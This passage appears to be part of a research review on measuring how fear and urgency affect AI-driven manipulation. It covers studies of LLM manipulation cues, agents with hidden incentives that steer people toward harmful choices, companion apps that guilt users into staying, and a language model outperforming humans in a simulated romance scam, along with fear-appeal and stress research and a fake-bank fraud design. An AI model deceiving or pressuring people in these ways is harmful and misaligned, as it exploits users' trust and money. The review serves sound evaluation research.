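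The reliability of these rates depends on the judge. The researchers first tested it on clear examples that outside experts had labelled, and its accuracy was 94.8%. They then built a harder test from replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged. On this test, its accuracy fell to 57.3% when measured against two human raters. Its precision was 69.9%, so the raters disagreed with about 30% of the cues it reported.

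The human ratings are not a reliable standard either. On a small sample of the hard cases, agreement between experts and the judge was 0.15, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement between experts and lay raters was −0.046, slightly worse than chance. Experts and lay raters evidently disagree about what manipulation looks like in borderline cases, and a better judge would not resolve that disagreement.

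Errors of this kind distort low rates more than high ones. Suppose a judge catches 94% of the replies that contain a cue and wrongly flags 4% of the rest. If 50 out of 1,000 replies contain a cue, it flags 47 correctly and 38 wrongly, so the apparent rate is 8.5% when the true rate is 5%. If 280 replies contain a cue, it flags 263 correctly and 29 wrongly, so the apparent rate of 29.2% is close to the true 28%. The gap between the two groups is therefore probably real. The 8.8% is much less reliable, which is a problem because developers would use that figure to estimate how often a model manipulates people without being instructed to.

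### Whether appeals to fear backfired

In policy conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, participants were less likely to change their beliefs or to act as the model urged. Beliefs changed more in conversations where it maligned a group or cast doubt on the people and institutions around the participant. Akbulut and colleagues revised these results after finding a data filtering error, so the corrected paper is the one to cite.

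The results don't show that frightening people is ineffective, because the researchers did not decide at random which participants would encounter fear. The model chose, and it may have turned to fear when someone was already resisting. Suppose that 100 participants are open to persuasion and 100 are resistant, and that 60% of the open ones and 20% of the resistant ones will change their minds whether or not the model uses fear. If the model tries fear on 10 of the open participants and 60 of the resistant ones, about 26% of those 70 people will change their minds, compared with about 48% of the other 130, even though fear has no effect.

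- Of the 70 people who encounter fear, 18 change their minds (26%).
- Of the 130 who don't, 62 change their minds (48%).

Fear appears to have cut persuasion almost in half, even though it had no effect. With a somewhat different mix, a tactic that works could look useless. Fear may also have put people off, since people who notice pressure sometimes push back against it (psychologists call this reactance). The correlations are consistent with both explanations.

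There are also statistical reasons for caution. Eight cues and four outcomes allow up to 32 correlations, and at the usual 5% threshold one or two would look significant by chance alone. The researchers did not correct for this, and they present the results as exploratory. All the conversations were about public policy, where an appeal to fear might concern job losses or surveillance. Such appeals are very different from a threat against someone's own savings.

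The researchers calculated correlations only for cues with more than 150 observations, and their written results do not include one for false urgency.

They also did not ask whether participants felt afraid or rushed. Their questionnaires covered experience with AI, attitudes to it, impressions of the chatbot and, where relevant, financial literacy, attitudes to financial risk and health-consciousness. The closest item to a treatment check asked participants to rate how enjoyable the conversation was. In the policy experiments, the average rating was 4.09 out of 5 in the manipulation group and 4.08 in the goal-only group, even though the judge found cues more than three times as often in the manipulation group. These ratings give little reason to think that many participants were frightened, although people can enjoy a conversation that contains something alarming.

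The researchers also set no time limit for participants. The model could claim that time was short, but the experiment had no real time pressure to compare with that claim.

### Hidden aims and harmful choices

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, made mistakes easier to identify by writing scenarios with one best option and three harmful ones. Their 233 participants each considered three hypothetical scenarios, either about buying something or about an emotional difficulty such as a conflict. The harmful options included buying a product that did not exist or one that was more than the person needed and, in the emotional scenarios, blaming oneself.

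Participants rated the options, talked to one of three AI agents and rated the options again. The neutral agent tried to help them. The manipulative agent had a hidden incentive to promote a harmful option. The strategy agent also had hidden objectives and a set of established psychological tactics for achieving them.

In the financial scenarios, people switched to a harmful option in 61.4% of cases with the manipulative agent, 59.6% with the strategy agent and 28.3% with the neutral agent. The abstract gives 35.8% for the neutral agent, still far below the other two. In the emotional scenarios, the figures were 42.3%, 41.5% and 12.8%, in the same order.

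Comparing two conversations is better than comparing a conversation with a set of cards, but the neutral agent gave good advice. In financial cases, 31.7% of people who talked to it switched to the best option, compared with 5.3% of those who talked to the manipulative agent. The difference between the groups therefore combines the effect of bad advice with the loss of good advice. An agent that discussed an unrelated topic would have made a useful third comparison.

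The strategy agent did no better than the agent with only a hidden aim, and Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden objective is enough to cause harm, which seems fair. But the experiment can't rule out that pressure adds to the harm, because the strategy agent hardly used any. Urgency appeared in 3.0% of its replies about money and 0.3% of those about emotional problems, and guilt in 2.4% and 5.1%. Its most common tactic was to make people feel good, which accounted for 29.8% and 45.8% of replies, so the experiment mostly tested whether adding charm to a hidden aim made a difference.

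The experiment was also small, with about 39 people per group if the 233 participants were spread evenly over two types of scenario and three agents. The ratings suggest that averaging over the financial and emotional scenarios may obscure differences between the agents. In the financial scenarios, the strategy agent raised ratings of the hidden option by 0.68 standard deviations compared with the neutral agent, and the plain manipulative agent raised them by 0.48. In the emotional scenarios, the strategy agent raised them by 0.34 and the plain manipulative agent by 0.56.

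The tactics may also have made people suspicious. In the financial scenarios, 28.9% of people who interacted with the strategy agent spontaneously mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 13.2% for the manipulative agent and none for the neutral one. Even so, 78.9% found the strategy agent helpful. If charm makes people this suspicious, a frightening message might well do so too, and an evaluator who records only final choices would miss that suspicion.

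### Emotional wording and faulty arguments

A frightening message could do harm by making people worse at noticing its flaws. Chen, Greschner and colleagues (2025) examined this in *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred* using logical fallacies, which are arguments whose conclusions don't follow from their premises. They had language models rewrite each of 200 short fallacious arguments four times to make it more emotional without changing the reasoning, which gave them 1,000 arguments including the originals. Three people read each argument, said which of five fallacies it contained, if any, named the emotion they felt most strongly and rated how convincing it was.

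Readers were worse at identifying fallacies in the emotional versions. The researchers scored them with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls both when people miss a fallacy and when they mistake one type for another. The score was 0.563 for the original arguments and about 14.5% lower, in relative terms, for the rewritten ones. The share of arguments that readers recognised as faulty at all fell from about 91% to 86%. Readers tended to do better on the versions with more added text, so length doesn't explain the drop. Swapping in emotionally loaded words added the least text but hurt readers' performance most for three of the four models.

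When readers said that fear was their strongest emotion, their F1 was 0.283, the lowest for any emotion. It was 0.437 when they reported no particular emotion and 0.528 when they reported enjoyment. This is the most direct evidence in these experiments that fear is associated with poor judgement.

Chen and colleagues chose which wording each reader saw but didn't control whether the reader felt afraid, so the result isn't evidence that fear caused the poor judgement. The mistake may have come first, because a reader who misses the flaw in an alarming argument has more reason to be alarmed by it. Fear was also the emotion readers reported least often.

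One reason is that the models were bad at producing the emotion the researchers had asked for. In a preliminary check, people saw a different emotion from the intended one in a rewritten argument in 74% of cases. Readers in the main study reported feeling no emotion almost half the time. An experimenter who relied on the prompt, without checking whether the text produced the intended emotion, would not have been studying that emotion's effects.

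Because every argument in the study was faulty, the results also can't show whether readers became worse at telling sound arguments from faulty ones (discrimination) or more willing to accept any argument (response bias). Either would have lowered their scores. The change in how convincing they found the arguments was tiny in any case, at about 0.04 standard deviations.

### Emotional replies to people who are leaving

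The clearest experimental evidence on emotional messages from a chatbot concerns the everyday decision of when to stop talking. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines how companion apps, which offer friendship or romance with an AI character, respond when a user says goodbye.

They began with an audit of six apps. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with a character and then said it was leaving, 200 times per app. In five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies used at least one manipulative tactic, such as suggesting that the user was leaving too soon, that the character would suffer, or that the user could not leave without permission. The rate ranged from 13.5% in Chai to 59% in PolyBuzz. The sixth app, the wellness service Flourish, produced no manipulative replies, and including it lowers the average to about 31%. These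 rates come from scripted users after a very short chat, and real users with months of history might see more or less manipulation.

An experiment with 1,161 adults then tested whether the tactics work. Participants all chatted with the same AI companion for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. The researchers randomly assigned each person a reply, either a polite farewell or one of five manipulative messages, and let them leave whenever they liked. Random assignment makes this a much better test of the tactics' effects than counting the cues a model uses.

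| Reply to the goodbye | Average extra time | Average extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| Polite farewell | 16 seconds | 0.23 |
| Hint that there was something more to say | 98 seconds | 3.60 |
| Refusal to let the user go | 63 seconds | 1.59 |
| Pressure to answer a question | 55 seconds | 1.46 |
| Complaint that the user was leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 0.98 |
| Claim that the character needed the user | 42 seconds | 0.93 |

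All five manipulative replies kept people longer than the polite farewell did. The researchers call the most effective one "fear of missing out", but it is not a fear appeal in the sense used here because it contains no threat.

Afterwards, participants rated how angry, guilty and curious they had felt just after the reply, and how interested they had been in continuing for fun. Curiosity helped to explain why the hint worked. Angrier participants tended to send more messages but not to stay longer, which is consistent with people writing back to object and then leaving. Guilt and enjoyment explained none of the effect. De Freitas and colleagues did not ask about fear, so their results can't show whether it kept anyone talking, even after the most threatening message, the refusal to let someone leave.

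The polite farewell is also an imperfect comparison because it brought the conversation to a natural end, while several of the manipulative replies strongly prompted an answer. A friendly, unmanipulative question might also have kept people talking for a while. No group received one, so it is unclear how much of the extra time came from emotional pressure.

People who reply to a manipulative message have not necessarily complied with it. The researchers read 250 conversations in which someone had replied to such a message. In about 75% of them the person repeated that they were leaving, and in about 43% they were just being polite. A system that recorded every further message as a success for the chatbot would have counted people who were still leaving. In a last experiment, the same tactics made people more willing to abandon the app and criticise it to others, and coercive and needy messages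 had the strongest effect. A message can therefore work at first and be resented soon afterwards, as one would also expect with a scam.

Losing a few minutes to a conversation is much less serious than losing savings, and real fraud often depends on trust built over a longer period. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2026), Gressel and colleagues compared a language model with human operators in a week-long experiment modelled on romance scams. Compliance with requests was 46% for the model and 18% for the humans, and participants also trusted the model more. The experiment varied who talked to participants but not the use of fear, so it doesn't show how fear affects compliance.

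### The comparison that nobody has made

Together, the experiments give good reason to think that a chatbot with a hidden aim can lead people to worse choices, even without elaborate tactics. Emotional messages can also change what people do in the next few minutes, and emotional wording can make bad reasoning harder to spot. The evidence that fear in particular has either of these effects is much weaker. The only evidence is two sets of correlations, one linking fear to less persuasion and the other linking it to poorer judgement. In both cases, the fear may have resulted from how the person was already responding.

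None of the researchers randomly assigned people a frightening or calm version of the same false claim and request, with a check that the frightening version caused more fear, and none did the equivalent for urgency. But most of the methods for such an experiment exist. Chen and colleagues showed how to change the emotional tone of a message while largely preserving its argument, Sabour and colleagues wrote choices with known bad options, and De Freitas and colleagues randomly assigned single messages and asked people how they felt. An experimenter who combined these methods would still have to decide how frightening to make the message.

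## Deciding how to vary fear

Most research on frightening messages comes from health campaigns. Psychologists have argued since at least 1953 about whether scaring people makes them look after themselves or stop listening. They have produced a theory of why some scares fail and hundreds of experiments to test it against. But most of the experiments used truthful warnings meant to get people to do something good for them. Applying the results to messages meant to get people to do something harmful is an inference, and some results transfer better than others.

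### How a fear appeal may work

The communication researcher Kim Witte introduced the extended parallel process model in *Putting the fear back into fear appeals* (1992). Her *Generating Effective Risk Messages* (1995) explains it for people who write public warnings. According to the model, someone who receives a frightening message makes two judgements.

People first judge how bad the threat would be and how likely it is to happen to them. If either seems low, they ignore the message. Witte's example is radon, a natural gas that can cause lung cancer. In 1988, US authorities announced that 80 million households should test for it. The tests were cheap and simple, but few people responded, because they underestimated the danger and assumed that their own homes had less radon than average.

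People who do feel threatened then judge whether the remedy would work (response efficacy) and whether they could carry it out (self-efficacy). If the message doesn't include this information, they rely on past experience.

As long as the remedy seems equal to the threat, people try to control the danger, usually by following the advice. Once the threat seems greater than anything they can do about it, they try to control their fear instead. They may avoid thinking about the threat, deny it, or decide that the speaker is manipulating them and resist. Witte calls the point where they switch the critical point. For someone who is moderately confident in the remedy, a more frightening message works better up to that point and then stops working.

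The fake bank message rates highly on both judgements. Losing one's savings is severe, the thieves are supposedly already at work, and moving the money takes a minute. The model therefore predicts that the customer will act. That would be the good outcome in a health campaign, and denial the bad one, but in a fraud the recommended action causes the harm. A customer who disbelieves the message or hangs up in annoyance keeps her money.

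She could also protect herself by calling her real bank, an option the message leaves out. A fraudster can make that look useless by telling her the branch staff are helping the thieves. An evaluator should therefore ask participants how well they thought each option would work, including those the chatbot didn't offer.

The model is more useful for choosing what to vary than for predicting results. Threat and efficacy have no common scale, so nobody can say beforehand where the critical point lies. If a frightening message fails, a supporter of the model can always say it went past that point. Witte wrote in 1995 that researchers had not yet explored the idea.

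### Reactance and the moderate dose

Reactance is the urge to push back when someone seems to be taking away your freedom to choose. It combines anger with critical thoughts about the message. In Witte's model it is one way of coping with fear, but a message can also provoke it just by being bossy. The warning "thieves have your password" threatens the customer's savings, and adding "you must do exactly as I say" also threatens her freedom to decide.

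The meta-analysis *Message effects on psychological reactance* pools 33 studies from 2005 to 2024. Language that threatened people's freedom increased reactance, but the effect was fairly small (a correlation of 0.20). It is less clear how much this reduces persuasion. In *Words that trigger*, Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025) pooled health studies with 10,658 participants and noted that earlier findings on this point were inconsistent.

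A calm message and a frightening one should be equally bossy. Suppose the calm one makes suggestions and the frightening one gives orders. If fear raises compliance by 10 percentage points and the orders lower it by 10, both groups will comply equally often, and the experimenter will wrongly conclude that fear has no effect. Ready-made questions can help check whether people find the messages equally bossy. The trial *Reactance to Social Authority in a Sugar Reduction Informational Video* used four statements, including "The message tried to pressure me", and separate ratings of irritation and anger.

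The related moderate-dose hypothesis holds that some fear motivates people but a lot of it makes them defensive. *Appeal to fear in health care* recounts three defensive reactions that Janis and Feshbach described in 1953: not paying attention, turning on the speaker, and avoiding or playing down the threat. If the hypothesis is right, persuasion rises with fear and then falls, so an experiment that uses only one very frightening message could miss the effect.

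### What the health experiments found

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) pooled 248 samples from 127 articles, with 27,372 participants. Frightening messages moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction by an average of 0.29 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from 0.22 to 0.35. This measure, written d, is different from d′, which measures discrimination. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person who saw the frightening message scored higher than about 61% of the comparison group.

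Some messages worked better than others:

| Feature of the message or action | Average effect (d) | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| Message said that the remedy works or that people can do it | 0.43 | 92 |
| Message said neither | 0.21 | 154 |
| People had to act once | 0.43 | 82 |
| People had to act repeatedly | 0.21 | 166 |
| Message stressed both severity and personal risk | 0.39 | 78 |
| Message stressed neither | 0.12 (interval includes zero) | 17 |

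Effects were also slightly larger in samples with more women. These are comparisons between studies, so other differences between the studies could explain the patterns. If the patterns hold for fraud, they are worrying, because the bank message stresses a severe personal threat and calls for a single easy action.

The results support part of Witte's model. Messages were more persuasive when they included reassurance about the remedy, but they still worked without it. Witte and Allen's *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (2000) had found that strong fear changed behaviour most when combined with a convincing remedy and produced the most defensiveness when the remedy was weak.

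Tannenbaum and colleagues could test the moderate-dose hypothesis in only 21 samples, because the test requires at least three levels of fear in the same study. The effects of highly and moderately frightening messages differed by −0.05 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.34 to 0.24. They suggest that increasing fear beyond a moderate level has no further effect. They may be right, but the interval is also consistent with a noticeable fall or a useful gain. Results also varied widely across samples, and some studies may have labelled as "high" a level of fear that others labelled "moderate".

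Researchers measured self-reported fear in only 71 of the 248 samples. In those samples, the messages raised fear by one standard deviation and changed the outcomes by 0.30. An evaluator whose message barely frightens anyone should therefore expect a small effect at most, and will need a large sample to detect it.

The 0.29 figure may also include effects other than fear. When a study had several comparison groups, Tannenbaum and colleagues preferred one that had received no message. In those studies, people who received the frightening message also learned something about the danger, and that information alone could have changed their minds.

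Newer work gives more reason for caution about whether fear appeals change behaviour. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* (2024) reviewed 54 articles and found generally favourable effects on attitudes and intentions. But only one study measured behaviour, and it found that adding a fear appeal to a flipchart made no difference to how many people got a tetanus vaccine. *Are Fear Campaigns Effective for Increasing Adherence to COVID-Related Mitigation Measures?* reports several studies in which a threatening article made people feel more threatened without strengthening their intention to take precautions. Because the researchers measured perceived threat, they could rule out that the article had failed to alarm anyone. But the participants had already seen a lot of COVID news, so one more article may have added little.

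Kok and colleagues reject fear appeals more generally, arguing in *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* that they work only in very rare cases. Tannenbaum and colleagues' average of 0.29 is hard to reconcile with that view, but it comes from health messages and doesn't measure how a frightening chatbot would affect what people do with their savings. A person asked to send money to a stranger has more to lose and more reason to be suspicious than a student reading about sunscreen. But someone told that a theft is in progress has less time for doubts than someone warned of a disease that may develop in thirty years. An evaluator can use 0.29 as a rough guide when planning a study, but should not treat it as an estimate of the pressure effect.

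### Fear and anger

Different unpleasant emotions can affect people differently. *Emotional Arousal May Increase Susceptibility to Fraud in Older and Younger Adults* (Kircanski, Notthoff and colleagues, 2017) cites a 2003 experiment by Jennifer Lerner and colleagues in which anger made people more optimistic about risks and more willing to take them, while fear did the opposite. Lerner and the psychologist Dacher Keltner had explained the difference by arguing that angry people tend to see events as predictable and within their control, while frightened people tend to see them as uncertain and beyond their control.

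If this carries over to fraud, fear and anger should help different scams. Fear should make a "safe" account more attractive and a risky investment less so. Anger should make the investment more attractive than fear does, provided the person isn't angry with the seller.

Many questionnaires measure only how negative people feel, which hides the difference between fear and anger. Suppose that 30% of people who get a calm message comply. Of 100 people who get a frightening message, 50 become afraid and 45% of them comply, while the other 50 become angry with the chatbot and 15% of them comply. Overall compliance is still 30%. Because the negative-emotion score is high, the treatment check seems to have succeeded, and the experimenter concludes that frightening people makes no difference. Separate ratings of fear and anger would show that the message had provoked two different reactions. They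 would not prove that fear made the first group more compliant, because that group may have been more trusting to begin with.

### The experiment on arousal and fraud

Any strong excitement, not just fear, may also make people easier to exploit. Some fraudsters frighten people with warnings of stolen savings, while others excite them with news of a lottery win. Kircanski and colleagues tested this idea with 116 people aged 65 to 85 and 115 aged 30 to 40.

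Participants played eight rounds of a partly rigged reaction-time game for money. In the exciting version, players lost a large sum early in each round and then gradually won money to the sound of clapping or a cash register. In the unpleasant version, they won a large sum early and then gradually lost money to the sound of booing or a buzzer. In the calm version, they won or lost little or no money. After each round, participants spent 30 seconds looking at an advertisement that the US Federal Trade Commission had found misleading. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they believed it and how likely they would be to buy the product if cost didn't matter.

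| Difference from the calm version, in points | Exciting version | Unpleasant version |
|---|---|---|
| Intention to buy, both age groups | +0.49 | +0.50 |
| Intention to buy, older adults | +0.55 | +0.63 |
| Intention to buy, younger adults | +0.43 | +0.35 |
| Belief in the advertisement, both age groups | +0.07 | +0.23 |
| Belief in the advertisement, older adults | −0.18 | −0.03 |
| Belief in the advertisement, younger adults | +0.32 | +0.50 |

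(The figures for younger adults come from adding the published coefficients.) Among older adults and in both age groups combined, the effects on buying were statistically significant, but none of the effects on belief was. An evaluator who measured only belief could therefore have missed the change in what people intended to do.

Stanford News' *Financial fraud targeting older adults often involves appeals to emotions* reported that the researchers did not find the same effects in younger adults, but that doesn't mean younger people are immune. The published analysis found no significant difference between the age groups in how arousal affected them, and with only 20 to 26 people in each group, it could easily have missed one. Older adults reported a stronger intention to buy whichever version they played, but this difference was not significant after the researchers controlled for mental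 speed.

The main weakness is that these results cover only the 139 participants whose feelings changed as the researchers intended. When the researchers included everyone, the effect was weaker. Dropping people according to how they reacted undoes some of the benefit of random assignment. Suppose excitable people rate their intention to buy at 4 and placid people at 3, whatever game they play. If the researchers keep mostly excitable people in the rigged versions and mostly placid people in the calm one, a gap of nearly a point appears even though the game had no effect on intention to buy. Kircanski and colleagues found no differences at the start between the people they kept and the people they dropped, which is reassuring, but they may not have measured the trait that mattered. An evaluator should use a treatment check to see whether a message produced the intended feeling in the group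 as a whole, and keep everyone in the main analysis.

The experiment is also limited as evidence about fear. Losing money in a rigged game is frustrating, and the researchers suggest that it may have made people more willing to take risks, as anger does. They didn't ask which emotions people felt. The feelings were also incidental, since they came from the game and not the advertisements. Because every advertisement was misleading, we can't tell from the results whether people became worse at distinguishing misleading advertisements from honest ones or more willing to buy in general.

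The similar effects of winning and losing fit the idea that arousal matters more than the particular emotion. But arousal may not be the whole explanation. Among people who had been losing, those who felt worse reported a stronger intention to buy, even after the researchers controlled for arousal. In Chen and colleagues' study of faulty arguments, readers found arguments more convincing when they reported fear, enjoyment or sadness, and sadness is usually a low-arousal emotion.

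### Choosing what to compare

The most important comparison is between a calm and a frightening version of the same false claim and request. Both versions should mention the same ten-minute period and be about the same length. Otherwise, the experimenter may attribute an effect to fear when it came from differences in the information provided.

It is hard to write two messages that differ only in how frightening they are, because the claim that thieves are emptying an account is alarming even when stated calmly. If the experimenter changes only the wording, the two groups may be almost equally afraid. Making the threat milder in the calm version would increase the difference in fear, but it would also change what people are told. It is better to keep the facts the same and use a pilot study to find wordings that produce a clear difference in fear. If none do, the experiment can't separate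 the effect of fear from the effect of the claim itself, and the experimenter should report that.

Including an exciting but pleasant message helps the experimenter tell whether fear itself increases compliance or whether any arousing message would. For example, the chatbot could offer the customer a £200 bonus for moving her savings within ten minutes. The bonus is itself a reason to comply, so this message needs a calm version too. The experimenter can then compare what excitement adds to the bonus offer with what fear adds to the theft warning. Participants should rate arousal and pleasantness separately, to confirm that the two emotional messages were equally arousing and that only one was pleasant. If excitement and fear increase compliance by about the same amount, a developer who trains a model only to avoid threats will not have addressed its ability to manipulate people through excitement.

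Threat and remedy should vary independently. Suppose the results are as follows:

| Share who comply | Calm message | Frightening message |
|---|---|---|
| Easy remedy (one tap moves the savings) | 20% | 35% |
| Hard remedy (a long form that may not go through in time) | 10% | 10% |

An experimenter who used only the hard remedy would conclude that fear doesn't work. One who compared the frightening message and easy remedy with the calm message and hard remedy would attribute the whole 25-point difference to fear, when 10 points came from the easier remedy. Participants should also rate the remedy, because a change in wording may not have the intended effect. In the COVID studies, an article written to strengthen faith in the precautions made people more confident that they could follow them, but no more confident that the precautions worked.

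The number of fear levels matters because testing only one can hide an effect if that level is too high or too low. If compliance is 20% with a calm message, 35% with a moderately frightening one and 20% with a very frightening one, an experimenter who compares only the calm and very frightening messages will see no effect. An experimenter who tests only a mildly frightening message may also see no effect and wrongly assume that a stronger message would fail. People should report different levels of fear in response to the different messages. Ethical limits will cap how frightening the strongest message can be, so if compliance is still rising at that point, the experiment won't show how much further it could rise.

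Making all of these comparisons requires eight groups: a calm, a moderately frightening and a very frightening theft warning, each with both remedies, plus the two versions of the bonus offer. Few evaluators will be able to recruit enough people for that. With four groups, the best choice is probably the calm and frightening theft warnings and the calm and exciting bonus offers, all with the easy remedy, because a fraudster would want to make paying easy. If there is money for only two groups, they should be the two theft warnings. That experiment can show whether frightening people gets more of them to hand over their savings than calmly telling them the same lie, but not whether fear or arousal caused any difference.

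## Allowing for acute stress

A frightening theft warning may cause acute stress as well as fear. Stress outlasts the initial alarm, and the body's response changes over the following hour. Experimenters therefore have to choose when to ask people for their decision, as well as how frightening to make the message.

### Two bodily responses

When someone perceives a threat, the sympathetic nervous system responds within seconds. The body releases adrenaline and noradrenaline, and the heart beats faster. A slower hormonal response starts in the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain, and ends with the adrenal glands releasing cortisol. Cortisol levels in saliva usually peak about 21 to 40 minutes after the stressful event begins.

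Measurements in *TSST-OL* (Heyers, Pfeifer and colleagues, 2025) show the delay. In the study, 120 healthy adults went through a stressful mock interview on one day and had a friendly chat on another. At several points, they gave saliva samples and rated how stressful the situation had been.

| Minutes from the start | What people were doing or had just done on the stressful day | Stress rating (0–100) | Cortisol, stressful day (nmol/l) | Cortisol, friendly day (nmol/l) |
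|---|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | Getting used to the set-up | 5 | 2.47 | 2.55 |
| +7 | Preparing a speech | 37 | 2.36 | 2.26 |
| +26 | The speech and mental arithmetic | 62 | 3.59 | 2.36 |
| +56 | Unrelated computer tasks | 15 | 3.28 | 1.83 |

People already found the situation stressful after seven minutes, but their cortisol had not risen. After 56 minutes, their cortisol was still well above its level on the friendly day, even though they had moved on to tasks they found only slightly stressful.

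For the customer who gets the fake bank message, the timeline might look like this:

- **0 minutes:** She reads that thieves are about to empty her account.
- **2 minutes:** Her heart is racing, but her cortisol has hardly changed. If she moves her savings now, any effect of stress on her decision comes from the fast response.
- **10 minutes:** The supposed deadline passes, well before cortisol would normally peak.
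- **30 minutes:** If the message was stressful enough, her cortisol is near its peak. Her heart rate may already be back to normal.

In a study by Pabst, Brand and Wolf (2013), stressed people played a gambling game with known odds. Players avoided risk 5 and 18 minutes after the stress began, but took more risks at 28 minutes, when cortisol peaked. An experimenter who asks for a decision after two minutes is therefore testing people in a different state from one who asks after half an hour, and may get the opposite result.

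A saliva sample taken half an hour after the bank message could help show that the message caused stress, but not what state the customer was in when she paid. The slow cortisol response matters more in longer frauds. In *Psychological Processes of Telecommunications Fraud*, Huang, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed victims, some of whom had downloaded apps, taken out loans and made several transfers, which gives cortisol plenty of time to rise.

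### The Trier Social Stress Test

Most of what researchers know about acute stress and decisions comes from experiments that deliberately cause stress. The standard method is the Trier Social Stress Test, introduced in 1993. A participant has a few minutes to prepare for a mock job interview, then speaks for five minutes in front of two people, often in white coats, who keep their faces neutral. For the next five minutes, the participant does mental arithmetic aloud, such as counting down from 2,043 in steps of 17. A camera records the performance, or appears to.

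The test is stressful because strangers judge the participant on a difficult task. Control versions remove the judgement and make the task easier. In one, the participant talks about a favourite film in an empty room and then counts up in fives.

Researchers often count how many people respond with a cortisol rise of at least 1.5 nmol/l:

| Version | Participants | Share whose cortisol rose by at least 1.5 nmol/l |
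|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, in person | Many studies | Typically 70–80%, though criteria vary |
| At home, in person | 17 men | 82% |
| Video call, Meier and colleagues | 47 men and women | 64% |
| Video call, Heyers and colleagues | 120 men and women | 26% |

For the in-person home version, described in *TSST-home*, Skoluda, Ali and Nater (2026) sent the interviewers to participants' homes. They suggest that video calls produce a weaker response because people can distance themselves from a threat that exists only on a screen. But the average response can still be large. In *Validation of an online version of the Trier Social Stress Test* (Meier, Haub and colleagues, 2022), cortisol rose by 1.08 standard deviations from baseline to peak, compared with 0.925 in a meta-analysis of the laboratory test.

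Differences in the participants and procedures may explain part of the gap between the two online experiments. Meier and colleagues gave participants dextrose and had them stand during the test, whereas participants in Heyers and colleagues' experiment sat, and half joined the call from a room in the laboratory. The laboratory group had higher cortisol overall, probably because they were already tense about the experiment. If an evaluator brings people into a laboratory to read a chatbot's messages, the group that is meant to be calm may also be tense.

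Cortisol responses can also differ between men and women. In Meier and colleagues' experiment, cortisol reached an average of 14.4 nmol/l in men and 5.8 nmol/l in women, but their self-reported arousal did not differ significantly. An evaluator who used only cortisol to check whether the treatment had worked could wrongly conclude that the women had stayed calm.

The test takes about 15 minutes, including preparation. If a conversation starts immediately afterwards and lasts nine minutes, like the average political chat in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the participant makes a decision about 24 minutes into the stress response, when cortisol may be at its peak. To study the fast response alone, the experimenter would have to ask for the decision much earlier, perhaps during the preparation period.

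### How stress affects risk-taking and trust

Katrin Starcke and Matthias Brand's 2016 meta-analysis pooled 32 comparisons of stressed and unstressed people making choices with uncertain outcomes. Stressed people took more risks, sought rewards more and made worse choices, but the average difference was small, at 0.17 standard deviations. The difference was 0.26 in tasks where taking risks was a bad strategy and close to zero in the others. This pattern is worrying for fraud, where taking the risk is usually a mistake.

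Individual experiments have produced conflicting results, however. In *Making decisions immediately post-stress*, people chose between a certain win and a gamble with a 10%, 25% or 50% chance of winning, and they gambled less often after stress. Findings on sex differences also conflict. *Risky Decision Making Under Stressful Conditions* lists some studies in which stress made men take more risks and women fewer, others in which it made men more cautious, and others in which the sexes did not differ.

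These results are also hard to apply to the bank message because it is unclear which choice the customer would see as risky. In a gambling task, the risky option is obvious. The bank message presents moving the savings as the safe option, so stress might make the customer more likely to move them by making her more cautious. An investment scam openly offers a gamble, so stress would help the fraudster there if it made people take more risks. An evaluator who includes both kinds of offer should expect that stress could affect responses to them differently, and should ask participants how risky each option seemed.

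An evaluator also needs to know whether stress makes people worse at telling good offers from bad. *Trait Anxiety Leads to "Better" Performance?* describes earlier research on uncertain choices as mixed. Stress may stop people from learning from the results of their decisions, but it may also make them more attentive and improve their choices. If stress made the customer less attentive to the details of a chatbot's offers, she could become worse at telling good ones from bad even if she said yes no more often overall, whereas greater attention could help her spot the bad ones.

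Stress might also make people want money sooner, which would help a fraudster who offers a quick payout. Forbes, Nitschke and colleagues (2024) tested this in *No effects of acute stress on monetary delay discounting* by pooling 11 studies in which people chose between a smaller sum now and a larger sum later. Several earlier studies had found that stress made people favour the immediate money, but the pooled results showed no effect.

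Decisions that involve other people are more relevant to a chatbot. *The Effects of psychosocial stress on Social and Non-social Decision-making* (Kluwe-Schiavon, 2023) reviewed 27 studies that used the Trier test and concluded that stress tends to make people more cooperative and generous. In decisions that did not involve other people, the effects depended on sex, the time since the stress and how anxious the person had been beforehand.

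Stress may affect trust differently from generosity. In *The Effects of Social Context and Acute Stress on Decision Making*, participants could gamble money or entrust it to a partner. Unstressed people risked about the same amount either way, whereas stressed people gambled more but entrusted less. A stressed customer might therefore be more willing to send money to a fake relative who claims to be in trouble, but more suspicious of a fake bank that offers to protect her savings, so the two scams could produce opposite results.

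### Habit and intuition

Some researchers think stress shifts people from goal-directed behaviour, which depends on the result they want, to habits, which they carry out whether or not they still want the result. Lars Schwabe and Oliver Wolf supported this idea with two experiments published in 2009 and 2010. People learned which symbols on a screen would bring them chocolate milk or orange juice, and then ate chocolate pudding or oranges until they were full. Someone who is full of chocolate should stop choosing the chocolate symbol. Unstressed people did stop, but stressed people tended to keep choosing the symbol for the food they were full of.

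*Does stress consistently favor habits over goal-directed behaviors?* (Smeets, Ashton and colleagues, 2023) repeated both experiments with larger samples of 80 and 95 people. This time even the unstressed participants did not favour the food they still wanted, possibly because a large helping of one food had put them off both. Since the unstressed group was not goal-directed, the experiments could not show whether stress made people less so.

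*No evidence for increased habitual or decreased goal-directed action control* (Zwosta, Karcz and colleagues, 2025) used a different method with 129 people. After a stressful or a calm task, participants learned which key to press for each of eight pictures to win money or avoid losing it, practicing each one 98 times. The researchers then stopped the payments and asked for responses that sometimes conflicted with the trained ones. The old habits caused mistakes and slowed people down, but no more in the stressed group than in the calm one. The data were about five times more likely if stress had no effect than if it had one, given the researchers' assumptions about how large an effect might be.

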